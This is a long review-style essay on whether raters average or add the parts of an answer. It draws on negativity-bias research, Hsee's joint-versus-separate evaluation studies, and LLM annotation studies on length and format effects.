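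Seta, Haire and Seta (2008), in *Choices and affective reactions to negative life events*, argue that people respond to both the total and the average. They asked students to think and write about unpleasant events and rate how negative they felt, from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the rating was 59 for a severe event alone, such as an argument with a partner, and 47 for a severe event plus getting food on one's shirt. When asked to choose, 15 of the 20 students preferred the pair to the severe event alone.

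Adding can't explain the fall, even if the stain made the argument seem less serious. Seta and colleagues asked another group to rate the events separately. That group's ratings for the severe and the mild event added up to 78, compared with 53 for a severe event alone.

Similar events gave a different result. In the second experiment, 29 of 32 students preferred one mild event to two, according to the paper's summary, though a sentence in its results section mistakenly reverses the choice. The third experiment compared four situations, each rated by a different group of students.

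| Situation | Average negativity |
|---|---|
| One severe event (academic probation) | 63 |
| One mild event | 25 |
| One severe and one mild event | 36 |
| Six mild events | 55 |

An initial impression can explain why six mild events felt worse than one. If that impression is 0, the two results for mild events imply that it has about 1.9 times the weight of an event. But the same formula then predicts about 66 for the severe and mild events together, and the students gave 36. If every event has the same weight, no other initial impression with a positive weight fits all four results either. However, the averages are imprecise because each group had only about 16 students.

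Seta and colleagues explain such results with an averaging/summation model, which is a weighted mix of the two rules:

R = (a × average + b × sumᵗ) / (a + b)

Here R is the overall response, a is the strength of averaging, and b is the strength of adding. The exponent t is below 1, so each further part adds less to the total. With t = ½ and the same neutral initial impression as before, adding two parts of +1 to two parts of +3 lowers R from 2.11 to 1.91 when a = 3 and b = 1, but raises it from 2.34 to 2.52 when a = 1 and b = 3.

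A model that can predict either adding or averaging is hard to refute unless we have some other way to know which strengths apply. Seta and colleagues propose that people average more when the parts differ a lot and add more when they are similar. Hotaling and colleagues found a comparable pattern in a very different task. Nineteen students decided which of two families a face belonged to, and the top and bottom halves of the face could each give strong or weak evidence. Students were less accurate with a strong half and a weak half than with a strong half alone, but they were more accurate with two weak halves than with one. Averaging alone would explain the first result but not the second.

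### Filler in a long answer

Suppose an answer has three sentences worth 3 each, followed by ten sentences of minor interest worth 0.5 each. The filler raises the sum from 9 to 14, but it lowers the average from 2.25 to 1, counting the rater's neutral initial impression as a zero with the same weight as each sentence. Even harmless filler could therefore lower the rating if raters average. In Response A on the seasons, the remark that seasons change little near the equator is true and relevant, but a rater who averages might like the response better without it.

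The size of the effect is much harder to carry over from the experiments. An adjective in a list of four is hard to miss, but someone reading a long answer can skim. If a rater gives each filler sentence a tenth of the normal weight, the average falls only to 1.9. Raters may also judge whole paragraphs rather than sentences, which changes the number of parts. The study of presidents suggests that people average paragraphs too, though it used at most two at a time.

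Answers also have a structure that lists of adjectives lack. The order of adjectives in a description matters little, but a step in a proof may be useless alone and essential to the next step, so its value when judged separately is a poor guide to what it adds. Thompson's result suggests that a sentence that repeats a point should have a different effect from an equally good one that adds new information. Filler that is wrong may also carry more weight than a good sentence.

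Whether raters add or average could depend as much on their task as on the text. A rater judging how much a student would learn from a response has reason to add up its parts, while one judging how good a writer the model is has reason to average them. Having raters score the parts before giving an overall score might also draw their attention to the parts, as the memory instructions did in the scholarship study. Nobody has shown this, and the effect may not carry over because scoring a part is different from memorizing it.

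A rater who adds might also mark an answer down for filler because it takes time to read. Anderson's study of presidents suggests a way to separate the two explanations. Developers could add the same mildly useful sentence to a strong answer and a weak one. If reading time is the problem, the sentence should lower raters' judgments of both answers. If raters average, it should lower their judgment of the strong answer and raise their judgment of the weak one.

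## Does a bad part count for more than a good one?

If a rater averages the six sentences of Response A with equal weights, the false one gets a sixth of the total weight. Most people would expect it to get more. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that bad things affect us more than good ones, but much of it is about how strongly people react to a single bad thing, not how they combine it with good ones.

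*Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (Rozin and Royzman, 2001) gives the two effects separate names. Negative potency means that a bad thing affects us more than a good thing of the same objective size, as when losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases. Negativity dominance means that people judge a mixture of good and bad to be worse than the sum of its parts' separate values. For example, if losing $100 feels exactly as bad as winning $150 feels good, someone who does both should feel neutral overall, but negativity dominance would make them feel bad.

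Potency is the extra force a bad part has on its own, and it is already included in the value a rater gives that part. Dominance is any further weight that bad parts get when the rater combines the values. A rater who triples the negative values and then adds all the values together therefore shows potency without dominance.

Rozin and Royzman's taxonomy has two more entries, which have less to do with combining. As events come closer in time or space, bad ones get worse faster than good ones get better. People also distinguish more kinds of bad than of good. For example, Rozin and Royzman list 31 English words for pain and 14 for pleasure.

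The feelings in the money example need to be matched because averaging can otherwise look like extra weight on the bad part. A rater who averages a part worth 6 and a part worth −2 gets 2, which is less than the sum of 4, even though this rater weights both parts equally. With equally strong parts, say 4 and −4, adding and averaging both give 0, so a judgment below 0 means that the bad part counts for more.

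Rozin and Royzman have little direct evidence of this kind. When they asked people about losing and winning $100, most rated the combination as zero. In their unpublished data, people rated a sweater worn by both someone they liked and someone they disliked lower than the sum of their ratings for each wearer alone. They also asked 14 students to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. All 14 refused to press it, but they may have objected to hurting one person for another's benefit, and people can object to that however they combine good and bad.

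### Four experiments with adjectives

Better evidence comes from experiments that Birnbaum published in 1974. In the first, 300 students read pairs of adjectives, imagined a person with both traits, and rated how much they would like that person on a scale from 1 to 9, with 5 labelled as neutral. Birnbaum used three sets of adjectives, with 100 students for each. Every set paired each of five adjectives, ranging from very bad to very good, with each of five others, which made 25 pairs.

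Improving one trait made little difference to the ratings if the other was bad, so the lines diverged when Birnbaum plotted the results. Almost nine in ten students showed this pattern individually.

A weighted average with a separate weight for each level of adjective fitted the ratings closely. The examples in this table come from one of the three sets.

| Level | Example | Fitted value | Fitted weight |
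|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | Mean | 1.49 | 1.92 |
| Bad | Listless | 3.02 | 1.18 |
| Neutral | Solemn | 5.24 | 0.67 |
| Good | Lighthearted | 6.48 | 0.73 |
| Very good | Trustworthy | 7.83 | 0.90 |

A very bad adjective has about twice the weight of a very good one and almost three times the weight of a neutral one. The weighted average of a very bad and a very good adjective is 3.5, about halfway between "dislike" and "dislike slightly". Their plain average would be 4.7, just below neutral.

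Relative to the neutral point of 5, the very bad adjective scores −3.5 and the very good one +2.8. These sum to −0.7, but the combined judgment is −1.5, so the figures fit negativity dominance and not only potency. The good trait still helps considerably, since the rating is 3.5 out of 9 rather than the 1.5 that the minimum rule predicts.

The exact weights are uncertain, because the model used ten fitted numbers to match 15 data points. The range model uses only one extra number, for the gap between the two traits, and it explained about 80% of what a constant-weight average left unexplained. Both models give the worse trait more weight, and Birnbaum concluded that the data weren't enough to choose between them. Simple multiplication predicts straight lines, so the curves in some of the lines are evidence against it.

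The divergence made up only about 5% of the variation in the average ratings, so a model that simply added the traits would predict most of the ratings well. But its predictions would be consistently too high for people with both good and bad traits and too low for people with only good ones.

### Ruling out the rating scale

Uneven use of the scale could still explain this result, and Birnbaum found that stretching the ratings suitably could remove nearly all of the divergence. The other three experiments address this possibility.

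In the second experiment, each group of students answered in a different way, and the plotted lines diverged for every group. One group rated how much they would dislike each person, one used a 20-point scale with sample traits at each end, and one made marks on a line. A fourth group used no numbers and instead picked the pair of adjectives that best matched the person, from a list of 22 pairs of equally likable adjectives.

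In the third experiment, 90 students used a nine-point scale for two tasks with the same adjectives. They rated how much they would like a person with two traits, and how much more they would like a person with one of those traits than a person with the other. The lines for the combined traits diverged, while those for the comparisons were nearly parallel. If the students had used the scale unevenly in the same way for both tasks, the lines for the comparisons should not have been nearly parallel.

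Birnbaum also told these students that the two words came from different acquaintances who knew the person well, and that the words were equally important and accurate. The divergence was just as clear, so greater trust in criticism than in praise probably didn't cause it.

In the fourth experiment, 195 students compared pairs of people, with each person described by two traits. A rating of 5 meant they would like both people equally, and a 9 meant they would like the second very much more. The table shows the ratings when the second person differed from the first only in having a good trait in place of a bad one.

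| Change in one trait | Other trait is bad | Other trait is good |
|---|---|---|
| Mean to trustworthy | 6.34 (phony) | 7.46 (sincere) |
| Phony to sincere | 6.31 (mean) | 7.42 (trustworthy) |
| Cruel to dependable | 6.15 (deceitful) | 7.95 (honest) |
| Deceitful to honest | 6.26 (cruel) | 7.89 (dependable) |
| Obnoxious to understanding | 6.35 (malicious) | 7.62 (loyal) |
| Malicious to loyal | 6.37 (obnoxious) | 7.58 (understanding) |

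If people add the values of the two traits, the two ratings in each row should be equal, even if people use the scale unevenly. Instead, the students rated the change from "mean" to "trustworthy" at 6.34 when the other trait was "phony" and 7.46 when it was "sincere". Of the 195 students, 170 mostly judged the change to be larger when the other trait was good, and 12 mostly judged it to be smaller.

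The argument assumes that students compared their impressions of the two people. If they had instead rated each person mentally and subtracted one rating from the other, any unevenness in those ratings would have carried over to the differences. But Birnbaum had asked them to form an impression of each person first, and the simplest interpretation of the results is that a bad trait really reduces the influence of a good one.

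### Rarity

One explanation for why a bad part would have more weight is that bad things are rarer. Most of the people and events we meet are at least fairly good, so a bad one stands out. What feels neutral may also shift toward what is usual. As Rozin and Royzman point out, this would leave bad things further from neutral than good ones.

Sperlich and Unkelbach, in *(No) Valence Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning*, studied how people come to like or dislike a neutral shape because they see it with a pleasant or unpleasant picture. Most such experiments use equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant pictures, and when they re-analyzed earlier data, they found no sign that the unpleasant ones had more effect. They then made one kind of picture rare. According to In-Mind's *Negativity Bias*, a magazine article about this work, one group saw four shapes with pleasant pictures and one with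 an unpleasant picture, while another group saw the reverse. The rare picture had the stronger effect whether it was pleasant or unpleasant.

Each shape appeared with only one kind of picture, so this is evidence about potency, not about how people combine good and bad. It still suggests the same mistake might count against a response more in a batch of accurate responses than in a batch full of errors.

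Bad information may also be more distinctive. Chicago Booth's *Why Negative News Sticks in Our Minds* reports a suggestion by Alves, Koch and Unkelbach that people notice bad information partly because it is unusual, while pieces of good information tend to resemble one another. Thompson's finding that near-synonyms add little to an impression is consistent with this. Five sentences that are all good for the same reason may count for less than five different merits, so a single error could have more influence on the overall judgment.

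### What a lie or a brilliant idea reveals

Skowronski and Carlston, whose work Rozin and Royzman review, explain that bad traits carry extra weight because they are more diagnostic, meaning that they better distinguish one kind of person from another. Dishonest people tell the truth most of the time, so a lie is stronger evidence of dishonesty than a true statement is of honesty. For ability, good performance is more revealing, because clever people sometimes do stupid things but people of low ability rarely do brilliant ones. People therefore still see someone as intelligent after one very intelligent act and three stupid ones.

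Invented numbers can show how large the effect could be. Suppose that honest people lie 2% of the time when lying would benefit them, and dishonest people 30%. A lie is 15 times as likely to come from a dishonest person. A true statement is only 1.4 times as likely to come from an honest person (98% against 70%), so it takes about eight true statements to cancel one lie. Now suppose that able people solve 30% of very hard problems and less able people solve 2%. By the same arithmetic, one solution outweighs about eight failures.

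If we start with even odds and treat each act as independent evidence, two acts give these probabilities:

| Judgment | Two bad acts | One bad, one good | Two good acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the person is honest | 0.4% | 9% | 66% |
| Probability that the person is able | 34% | 91% | 99.6% |

For honesty, replacing a lie with a truth raises the probability by about 8 percentage points if the other act is a lie, and by about 58 points if the other act is a truth. This resembles the divergence in Birnbaum's data, but here it follows from the laws of probability alone. For ability the pattern reverses, and the first success produces most of the increase.

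The extreme adjectives in Birnbaum's fourth experiment, such as "deceitful", "cruel" and "loyal", all describe character, where diagnosticity predicts that bad traits will dominate. The students did not compare people who were brilliant at one thing and hopeless at another, so the results may not apply to judgments of ability.

Rozin and Royzman doubt that diagnosticity fully explains why bad counts for more than good. A heroic act is probably as rare and as revealing as a murder, yet people don't think it makes up for one. They asked a few hundred students how many lives a murderer would have to save, risking his or her own life each time, to be forgiven. The median answer was 25. But forgiveness depends on what someone deserves, and the students might weigh good and bad acts differently when forming an impression of a stranger.

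### Narrow meanings and contamination

Bad traits may also weigh more because they indicate a person's likability more precisely. When Birnbaum asked 100 students how widely people with a given trait could vary in likability, they gave narrow ranges for bad traits and similarly wide ranges for neutral and good ones. If more precise traits weigh more, bad traits should weigh the most, and neutral and good traits about the same. The fitted weights roughly match this prediction. The first experiment also showed no significant divergence among pairs of good adjectives.

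The evidence for this explanation is mixed, though. When Birnbaum used the comparisons in the fourth experiment to correct for uneven use of the scale, the lines for two of the three sets kept diverging among neutral and good traits as well. That better fits the range model, which gives extra weight to the worse of two traits even when neither is bad.

Rozin and Royzman offer a different kind of explanation, based on contamination. They note that a cockroach can ruin a delicious meal by touching it, while no food can make a plate of cockroaches appetizing. They think this asymmetry may come from our reactions to germs, because a few germs can multiply and do great harm, and nothing good spreads in the same way.

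Kanouse and Hanson proposed that people give extra weight to a bad part only when they can't separate it from the good ones. For example, a rancid taste ruins a soup because it is in every spoonful, while a bad dish does much less damage to a buffet because guests can skip it. Lupfer, Weeks and Dupuis found no negativity bias when people compared wholly good persons with wholly bad ones. This supports the idea that the bias depends on good and bad being mixed, but it doesn't show that the bias arises because people can't separate them.

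A good context can make a bad trait seem worse. Rozin and Royzman mention work suggesting that people may judge an "irresponsible father" more harshly than someone who is merely irresponsible. Similarly, a false statement might seem worse in a confident, polished answer, perhaps because more readers would believe it.

A bad part is also easier to separate from the rest in some answers than in others. A reader can ignore a closed restaurant in a list of ten, but a mistake in the second step of a calculation affects everything after it. The reader also has to know which part is wrong. A rater who has found the false sentence in Response A can set it aside and use the other five, but a student who doesn't know which sentence is false can't.

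### How general is the effect?

Rozin and Royzman themselves describe negativity bias as "far from universal". People use positive words more often than negative ones, and most of the well over 100 memory findings that Matlin and Stang reviewed show that people remember pleasant material better. This memory advantage grows with time, so it may have little effect on raters who score a response straight after reading it. It could matter more for someone who forms an opinion of a chatbot over several months.

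Corns (2018), in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, rejects the general principle that bad is stronger than good. Her main objection is to an influential review by Baumeister and colleagues, which she says uses "strength" so loosely that almost any difference can support the principle. For instance, the review counts both slower and faster processing of bad information as signs of strength. If opposite results both count as support, no experiment can test the principle.

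Birnbaum's finding avoids this problem, because it concerns one kind of judgment and the ratings could have gone the other way. A stronger objection is Corns's argument that people may react to how informative or unexpected something is rather than to how bad it is. For example, an insult from a romantic partner may have more effect than a hug because people expect hugs. Corns cites Kellermann, who thought "informativeness effect" would be a better name and pointed out that a good trait such as "brilliant" can affect an impression more than a bad one such as "clumsy".

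Surprise within an experiment can't explain every result. In *Negative information weighs more heavily on the brain*, unpleasant pictures produced a larger brain response than pleasant ones, although both kinds were equally likely to appear and equally extreme and arousing. But this again is evidence about single pictures, and people may bring expectations from everyday life. *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition* (2026) describes the causes as "theoretically contested".

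People also differ in how much weight they give to good and bad, and *Positive versus Negative Valence* (Fazio, Pietri and colleagues, 2015) treats this relative weight as a lasting trait. *Focusing on the positive or the negative* reports two studies of how people revise their opinion of someone who changes for better or worse. In the first, people who define themselves largely through their relationships with others responded more to improvement than to decline. In the second, such people showed a weaker negativity bias, but it didn't reverse. Birnbaum's students all attended one university in California, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence about raters in other countries.

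### Is an error a lapse or a failure of ability?

If diagnosticity explains much of the effect, the weight of an error should depend on what kind of failure it resembles. An invented reference, for example, resembles a lie. Reliable writers almost never make up sources, so a single fake reference is strong evidence that a writer is unreliable. Ten real references are only weak evidence in the writer's favor, because unreliable writers also cite plenty of real sources. This argument depends only on how often good and bad sources do these things, so it applies whether or not a language model can be dishonest.

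An arithmetic slip in a difficult proof looks more like a failure of ability. Strong mathematicians also make slips, but weak ones rarely find the key idea, so a rater judging ability should give the idea more weight than the slip.

The false sentence about July in Response A is harder to classify. It seems to show a lack of knowledge, which is closer to a lack of ability than to dishonesty. But even an unreliable source could easily get the textbook facts in the five true sentences right, so they are weak evidence that the source is reliable. An error about an elementary fact is stronger evidence that it isn't. The error would therefore outweigh the true sentences, much as a lie would, even though it isn't immoral. So the difficulty of the task may matter more than the distinction between morality and ability. Errors should count most on easy questions and correct answers on hard ones.

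Raters have to judge the response, however, not its author's ability. A rater can admire the idea in a proof and still give it a low score because the final answer is wrong. An error is evidence about the source's reliability, which matters mainly for claims the rater hasn't checked. A rater who has looked up all six sentences in Response A knows that only the one about July is false and has no reason to doubt the other five. A rater who has looked up only that sentence has good reason to doubt the rest.

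If diagnosticity is the main cause, raters who check every claim should therefore punish a single error less than those who check only a few. If contamination is the main cause, thorough checking should matter much less, just as a diner who knows exactly where a cockroach touched the plate may still refuse the meal.

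## Does seeing two responses side by side change the rule?

Many of the experiments on averaging had people judge one description at a time. Raters often see two responses at once, and comparing things can reverse people's judgments of them.

In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 104 students to imagine shopping for dinnerware at a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 pieces, plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. A buyer who threw away the broken pieces would still have seven more than the smaller set contained.

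Students who saw only one set of dinnerware offered more for the smaller set, while those who saw both offered more for the larger one. Hsee found the same reversal with servings of ice cream.

| Option | Average price offered alone | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 24 pieces, all intact | $32.69 | $29.70 |
| 40 pieces, 31 intact | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| 7 oz of ice cream, overfilling a 5 oz cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
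| 8 oz of ice cream in a 10 oz cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |

The prices students offered for each dinnerware set separately look like averaging. If an intact piece is worth 1 and a broken one 0, the average piece in the larger set is worth 78% as much as in the smaller set, and students offered 71% as much for the larger set. When the sets were side by side, the offers looked more like adding, though the broken pieces seem to have lowered what students would pay for the larger set. It had seven more intact pieces, which would be worth about $8.70 at the smaller set's price per piece, but students offered only $2.33 more for it.

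Averaging can't explain the ice cream, because every spoonful is the same. The serving in the small cup simply contains less.

### Why a comparison matters

Hsee explains both results with an idea from an earlier paper, *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996). People who judge an option alone rely mostly on attributes that are easy to judge without a comparison, even if other attributes matter more. Few people know whether 8 ounces is a generous serving, but anyone can see whether a cup is full. When people see both servings, they can also tell which has more ice cream.

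In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) explain how separate ratings depend on what judges know. Suppose two applicants score 590 and 610 on an exam, and different people judge each applicant. Judges who know nothing about the exam will rate the two about equally. If they know that the average is 600, 610 looks good and 590 looks bad, but if the average is 500, both look good. Judges who know the best and worst possible scores can distinguish the applicants more finely. Someone who sees both scores needs none of this information to pick the higher one.

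The same idea applies to trade-offs. In one experiment, people set salaries for one or both of two programmers. One had written 70 programs in an unfamiliar language, and the other had written only 10 but had much better grades. People who saw only the experienced programmer offered $26,800, and people who saw only the one with better grades offered $32,700. People who saw both offered the experienced programmer more, $33,200 compared with $31,200. It's hard to tell whether 70 programs is a lot until you see that someone else has written 10.

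Completeness may also be hard to judge when a rater sees only one response. Response B on the seasons is a single correct sentence, and a rater who sees it alone may not notice what it leaves out. Suppose the rater gives it 5 for accuracy, 5 for clarity and 4 for completeness. Its average is 4.67, higher than Response A's 4.33. When the rater sees B next to A, the gaps in B become obvious, and the rater lowers its completeness score to 2, which brings its average down to 4. The rater now prefers A, despite averaging the scores both times. A preference can therefore reverse between formats because the scores for the parts change, even if the rule for combining them stays the same.

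### Do the results hold up?

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of Hsee's studies with 403 people. People who saw only one dinnerware set again valued the smaller set more, by 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 in the original. People who saw both sets side by side valued the larger one only 0.09 standard deviations more (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.23). The ice cream reversal replicated in both directions, but both effects were smaller than in the original.

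The format still mattered for the dinnerware, because the smaller set's clear advantage disappeared when people saw both sets. But this is weak evidence that they added up the pieces, unless the nuisance of nine broken pieces roughly cancelled the value of seven extra intact ones. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk about the replication, suggests that the proposed mechanism may be wrong when the surprising half of a result replicates and the obvious half doesn't. The ice cream result counts against that conclusion.

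### Averaging alone, adding side by side

Weaver and Garcia (2018), in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, conclude from four studies that people average when they judge a package alone and add when they judge two side by side. In one study, law professors judged candidates for a faculty job. Adding articles from middle-tier journals to a CV with a higher-tier publication lowered the professors' evaluation of a candidate they saw alone, but raised it when they compared two candidates.

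In another study, each further piece of mildly favorable information raised the judgment when people saw the options side by side and lowered it when they saw one alone, with a linear trend in both cases. A sum rises in equal steps, but a plain average falls by less each time. Starting with one item worth 4 and adding items worth 1 gives averages of 4, 2.5, 2 and 1.75. A test for a linear trend could easily detect that curve too, so the decline is compatible with averaging.

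Weaver and Garcia attribute the difference to a shift in the reference point. Someone reading one CV may compare a middling article with the better one above it, while someone reading two may compare it with the other candidate's CV, which has no such article. Averaging and adding differ in a similar way, since a rater who averages in effect compares a new part with the rest of the package, while one who adds doesn't compare it with anything. The same shift could explain the presenter's paradox, because presenters saw the package with and without the extra, while evaluators saw only one version.

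Other evidence suggests that the reference point changes when people see two options together. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* describes six experiments by Leclerc and co-authors, who found that products people consider better than average seem less attractive side by side than alone. Presumably people compare a good product with an ordinary one when they see it alone, but with the other good product when they see two together.

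The evaluability hypothesis has more trouble explaining the law professors' evaluations. Hsee expects people in the ice cream business to be less prone to the reversal because they know what 8 ounces is worth. Law professors should also know what a middle-tier article is worth, yet such articles still lowered their evaluations.

### A prediction for model answers

Adding true but minor sentences to a strong response raises the total value of its parts but lowers their average. If raters behave like Weaver and Garcia's participants, the longer version should score lower when rated alone but be preferred when raters see both versions side by side.

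This prediction extrapolates from CVs and product bundles to chatbots. It applies only if the extra material is good but weaker than the rest. If the added sentences were as good as the others, a longer response could win in pairs without being rated lower on its own. A preference for longer answers in pairwise tasks therefore supports only half of the prediction, because it doesn't show that raters would score those answers lower when they see them alone.

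The test also needs raters to score each response without comparing it to the other. Hsee and colleagues treat separate and joint evaluation as ends of a continuum, because people who judge options one after another may remember the earlier ones. On the Nvidia form, raters see and score both responses before choosing between them, so these scores may also involve a comparison. Hsee and colleagues also distinguish how many options people see from what kind of answer they give, such as a price or a choice. Annotation projects usually change both when they switch from ratings to pairwise choices.

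### The same responses in both formats

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings with side-by-side choices on 500 pairs of short answers from the language model Alpaca-7B. One group of 13 crowd workers scored the responses from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose between them. The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of the pairs. In most of the other pairs, one format gave a tie and the other didn't. The formats gave opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both had a winner.

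Bansal and colleagues also had annotators (both people and AI models) score the two responses side by side, on the same 1 to 7 scale used for separate scoring. The winner still differed between side-by-side and separate scoring in 58% of the comparisons. This suggests that asking annotators to choose rather than score isn't the only cause of the disagreement, although two rounds of separate scoring would also disagree to some extent.

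Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same 33 graduate students use both ratings and pairwise choices at different times. The students covered 720 pairs of responses. A student's ratings and choices led to the same verdict 60% of the time and opposite verdicts about 12% of the time. But two students choosing between the same pair of responses agreed only 59% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated a choice after three days often changed their minds. Ordinary inconsistency could therefore account for much of the disagreement between formats.

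Bansal and colleagues also checked length and found no effect in either format. Chosen and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, and human scores didn't rise or fall steadily with length. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that side-by-side comparison helps longer responses, because a 50-word answer has little room for filler.

One pair from that study seems to fit. Two of three annotators preferred a response about twice as long as its rival, while those who scored the responses one at a time gave it a 2 and the rival a 4. However, those scorers marked the longer response down for breaking the instructions, which included a word limit. The paper's abstract also describes a different pattern, in which people rate denser responses higher when scoring them one at a time and put accuracy first when comparing pairs.

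In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on long answers. They prompted the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to do 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality and recruited 51 lawyers to judge the results. Each lawyer scored individual outputs against a rubric for some tasks and compared outputs in pairs for others. In 99.3% of the pairs, the output intended to be better was also longer.

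The lawyers preferred the higher-quality output in 66.9% of pairwise choices. With rubric scores, it came out ahead 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. So the longer output had a bigger advantage in pairs, but the prediction requires it to do worse than the other output in single scoring, and it didn't.

The comparison isn't a clean test of averaging, though. Lawyers award or deduct points for each rubric item, so the score is a sum by design. The two outputs got the same number of points on about three quarters of the comparisons for individual criteria, so the rubrics may have missed much of the difference in quality. The extra material was also meant to improve the output, whereas the prediction concerns material weaker than the rest. And the lawyers scored three outputs for the same task one after another, so they could still compare them from memory.

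AI models that judge speech come closer to the predicted pattern. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), they chose speech with richer content in 57% to 85% of pairwise comparisons, but they did not consistently score it higher when rating responses one at a time. One of them, Gemini 2.5, tended to favor concise speech in those single ratings. This is weak evidence about human raters, who may read or listen differently.

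### Length or useful content?

When people compare two answers, they often prefer the longer one. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, found that human raters slightly preferred the longer response. This preference grew with the gap in length but weakened when the gap exceeded 100 words. The paper suggests that some of the longest answers may have contained gibberish.

A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information. Yang and colleagues tried to separate length from quality by reversing which output was longer. They kept the excellent output and generated a new version of the weaker one that was longer by the same amount. If the excellent output had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,200, the new version had about 2,800. Twelve lawyers made 300 of these comparisons, and the excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

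Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

Before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

After: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so about two thirds of the advantage is associated with length. The split assumes that the excellent output loses as much from being the shorter of the two as it gained from being the longer, and that nothing else changes. But the new versions may contain more useful analysis as well as more words, so L is not a pure measure of bias. The estimate of L is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.7 to 20.5 points.

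Another result suggests that the lawyers weren't simply adding up useful content. If they were, a larger gap in length should usually have meant a larger advantage. But in the original comparisons, the higher-quality output won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. The lawyers may have noticed which output was longer and taken that as a sign of thoroughness. The median comparison took less than two minutes, which is hardly enough time to read both outputs closely, given that they differed by about 600 words or more in half of the pairs.

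None of these studies added a mildly useful passage to a response and then tested the versions with and without it both alone and side by side, on the same scale. Raters can prefer longer model answers when they compare two at a time, and single and pairwise judgments often disagree, but the idea that raters average in one format and add in the other is still an extrapolation.

### Which format is more valid?

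Hsee argues that whether people should compare options side by side depends on what the judgment is for. People who compare two options are more likely to notice which is objectively better, but consumers usually experience one option at a time. A critic who reads two versions of a novel may recommend the one that readers, who will see only the published version, would enjoy less. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, describe a related argument by Hsee and Zhang that people often predict their feelings by comparing options but later experience only one.

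Chatbot users also normally see one answer at a time. If Hsee's argument carries over, single ratings should predict their satisfaction better than side-by-side comparisons do. Extra paragraphs that look thorough next to a short answer may just be tedious when users see only the long one.

Responses should also be accurate and complete, and seeing two side by side could be a more valid way to judge this than rating each alone, even though users never see the comparison. Someone who asks whether two drugs are safe together may be happy with an answer that omits a serious warning because they don't know the warning exists. A rater who sees the warning in another response can spot the omission. Similarly, a rater who doesn't know when Earth is closest to the Sun may check a response that says July if the other says January.

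The evidence is mixed on whether raters agree more when comparing two responses than when scoring one, though developers often prefer pairwise judgments for that reason. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47,320 human pairwise judgments of answers based on retrieved documents were more reliable and cost-effective than single ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging aesthetic quality also agreed more when comparing pairs. One expert's single scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65, so a 3 could mean different things depending on who gave it. But Dsouza and Kovatchev found similar agreement in both formats. Agreement alone also doesn't show that judgments are sound, since raters who all favor the longer answer will agree with one another.

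Testing the trained models doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on whether people compare the answers or rate them separately. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise choices, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the results with a reference model's answers, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the answers separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5 for the one trained on ratings. A developer who used only pairwise tests would see a large advantage for pairwise training data that separate ratings don't show.

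One compromise suggested by the evaluability hypothesis is to show raters one response at a time, as users see them, along with a list of the facts that a complete answer should contain. Raters could then notice omissions without seeing a longer answer that makes a concise one look incomplete.

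## Which qualities of a model's answer move its overall score?

The psychologists who studied adjectives could choose the parts of a description and vary them one at a time. A language model's answer comes with its qualities already combined, so researchers usually estimate the influence of each quality from ratings. They collect an overall judgment of each answer and separate scores for its qualities, then use regression to find the weights that best predict the judgment from the scores. Nearly all of these studies fit a weighted sum, in which a quality's weight is the change in the predicted judgment when that quality's score rises by one unit and the other scores stay the same.

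### Ten kinds of error

Hosking and colleagues ran an early study of this kind in 2023, using 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of these texts, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error, such as repetition, irrelevant material or the refusal of a reasonable request. A different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

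Hosking and colleagues predicted the overall score from ten types of error using a Lasso regression, which sets an error's weight to zero if the error adds little to the prediction. Six of the ten had nonzero weights. Refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request had much smaller weights. The four errors with zero weight were also the rarest, so the result doesn't mean that raters are indifferent to, say, harmful content.

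The small weight for factual errors is hard to interpret because factual errors, unlike refusals, are often not obvious. The crowdworkers who marked errors had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the instructions for the overall rating didn't mention checking. If one rater in four notices a factual error and takes off one point for it, the average reduction is a quarter of a point, and that will be its regression weight. Even raters who reject every response in which they notice a false statement will seem fairly tolerant of false statements if they miss most of them.

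The crowdworkers' error marks are also imperfect. Their agreement score was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. Regression tends to underestimate the weight of anything measured badly, so it may understate how much factual errors matter. In a later experiment on confident wording, crowdworkers marked far fewer factual errors than Hosking and colleagues found by checking the texts themselves.

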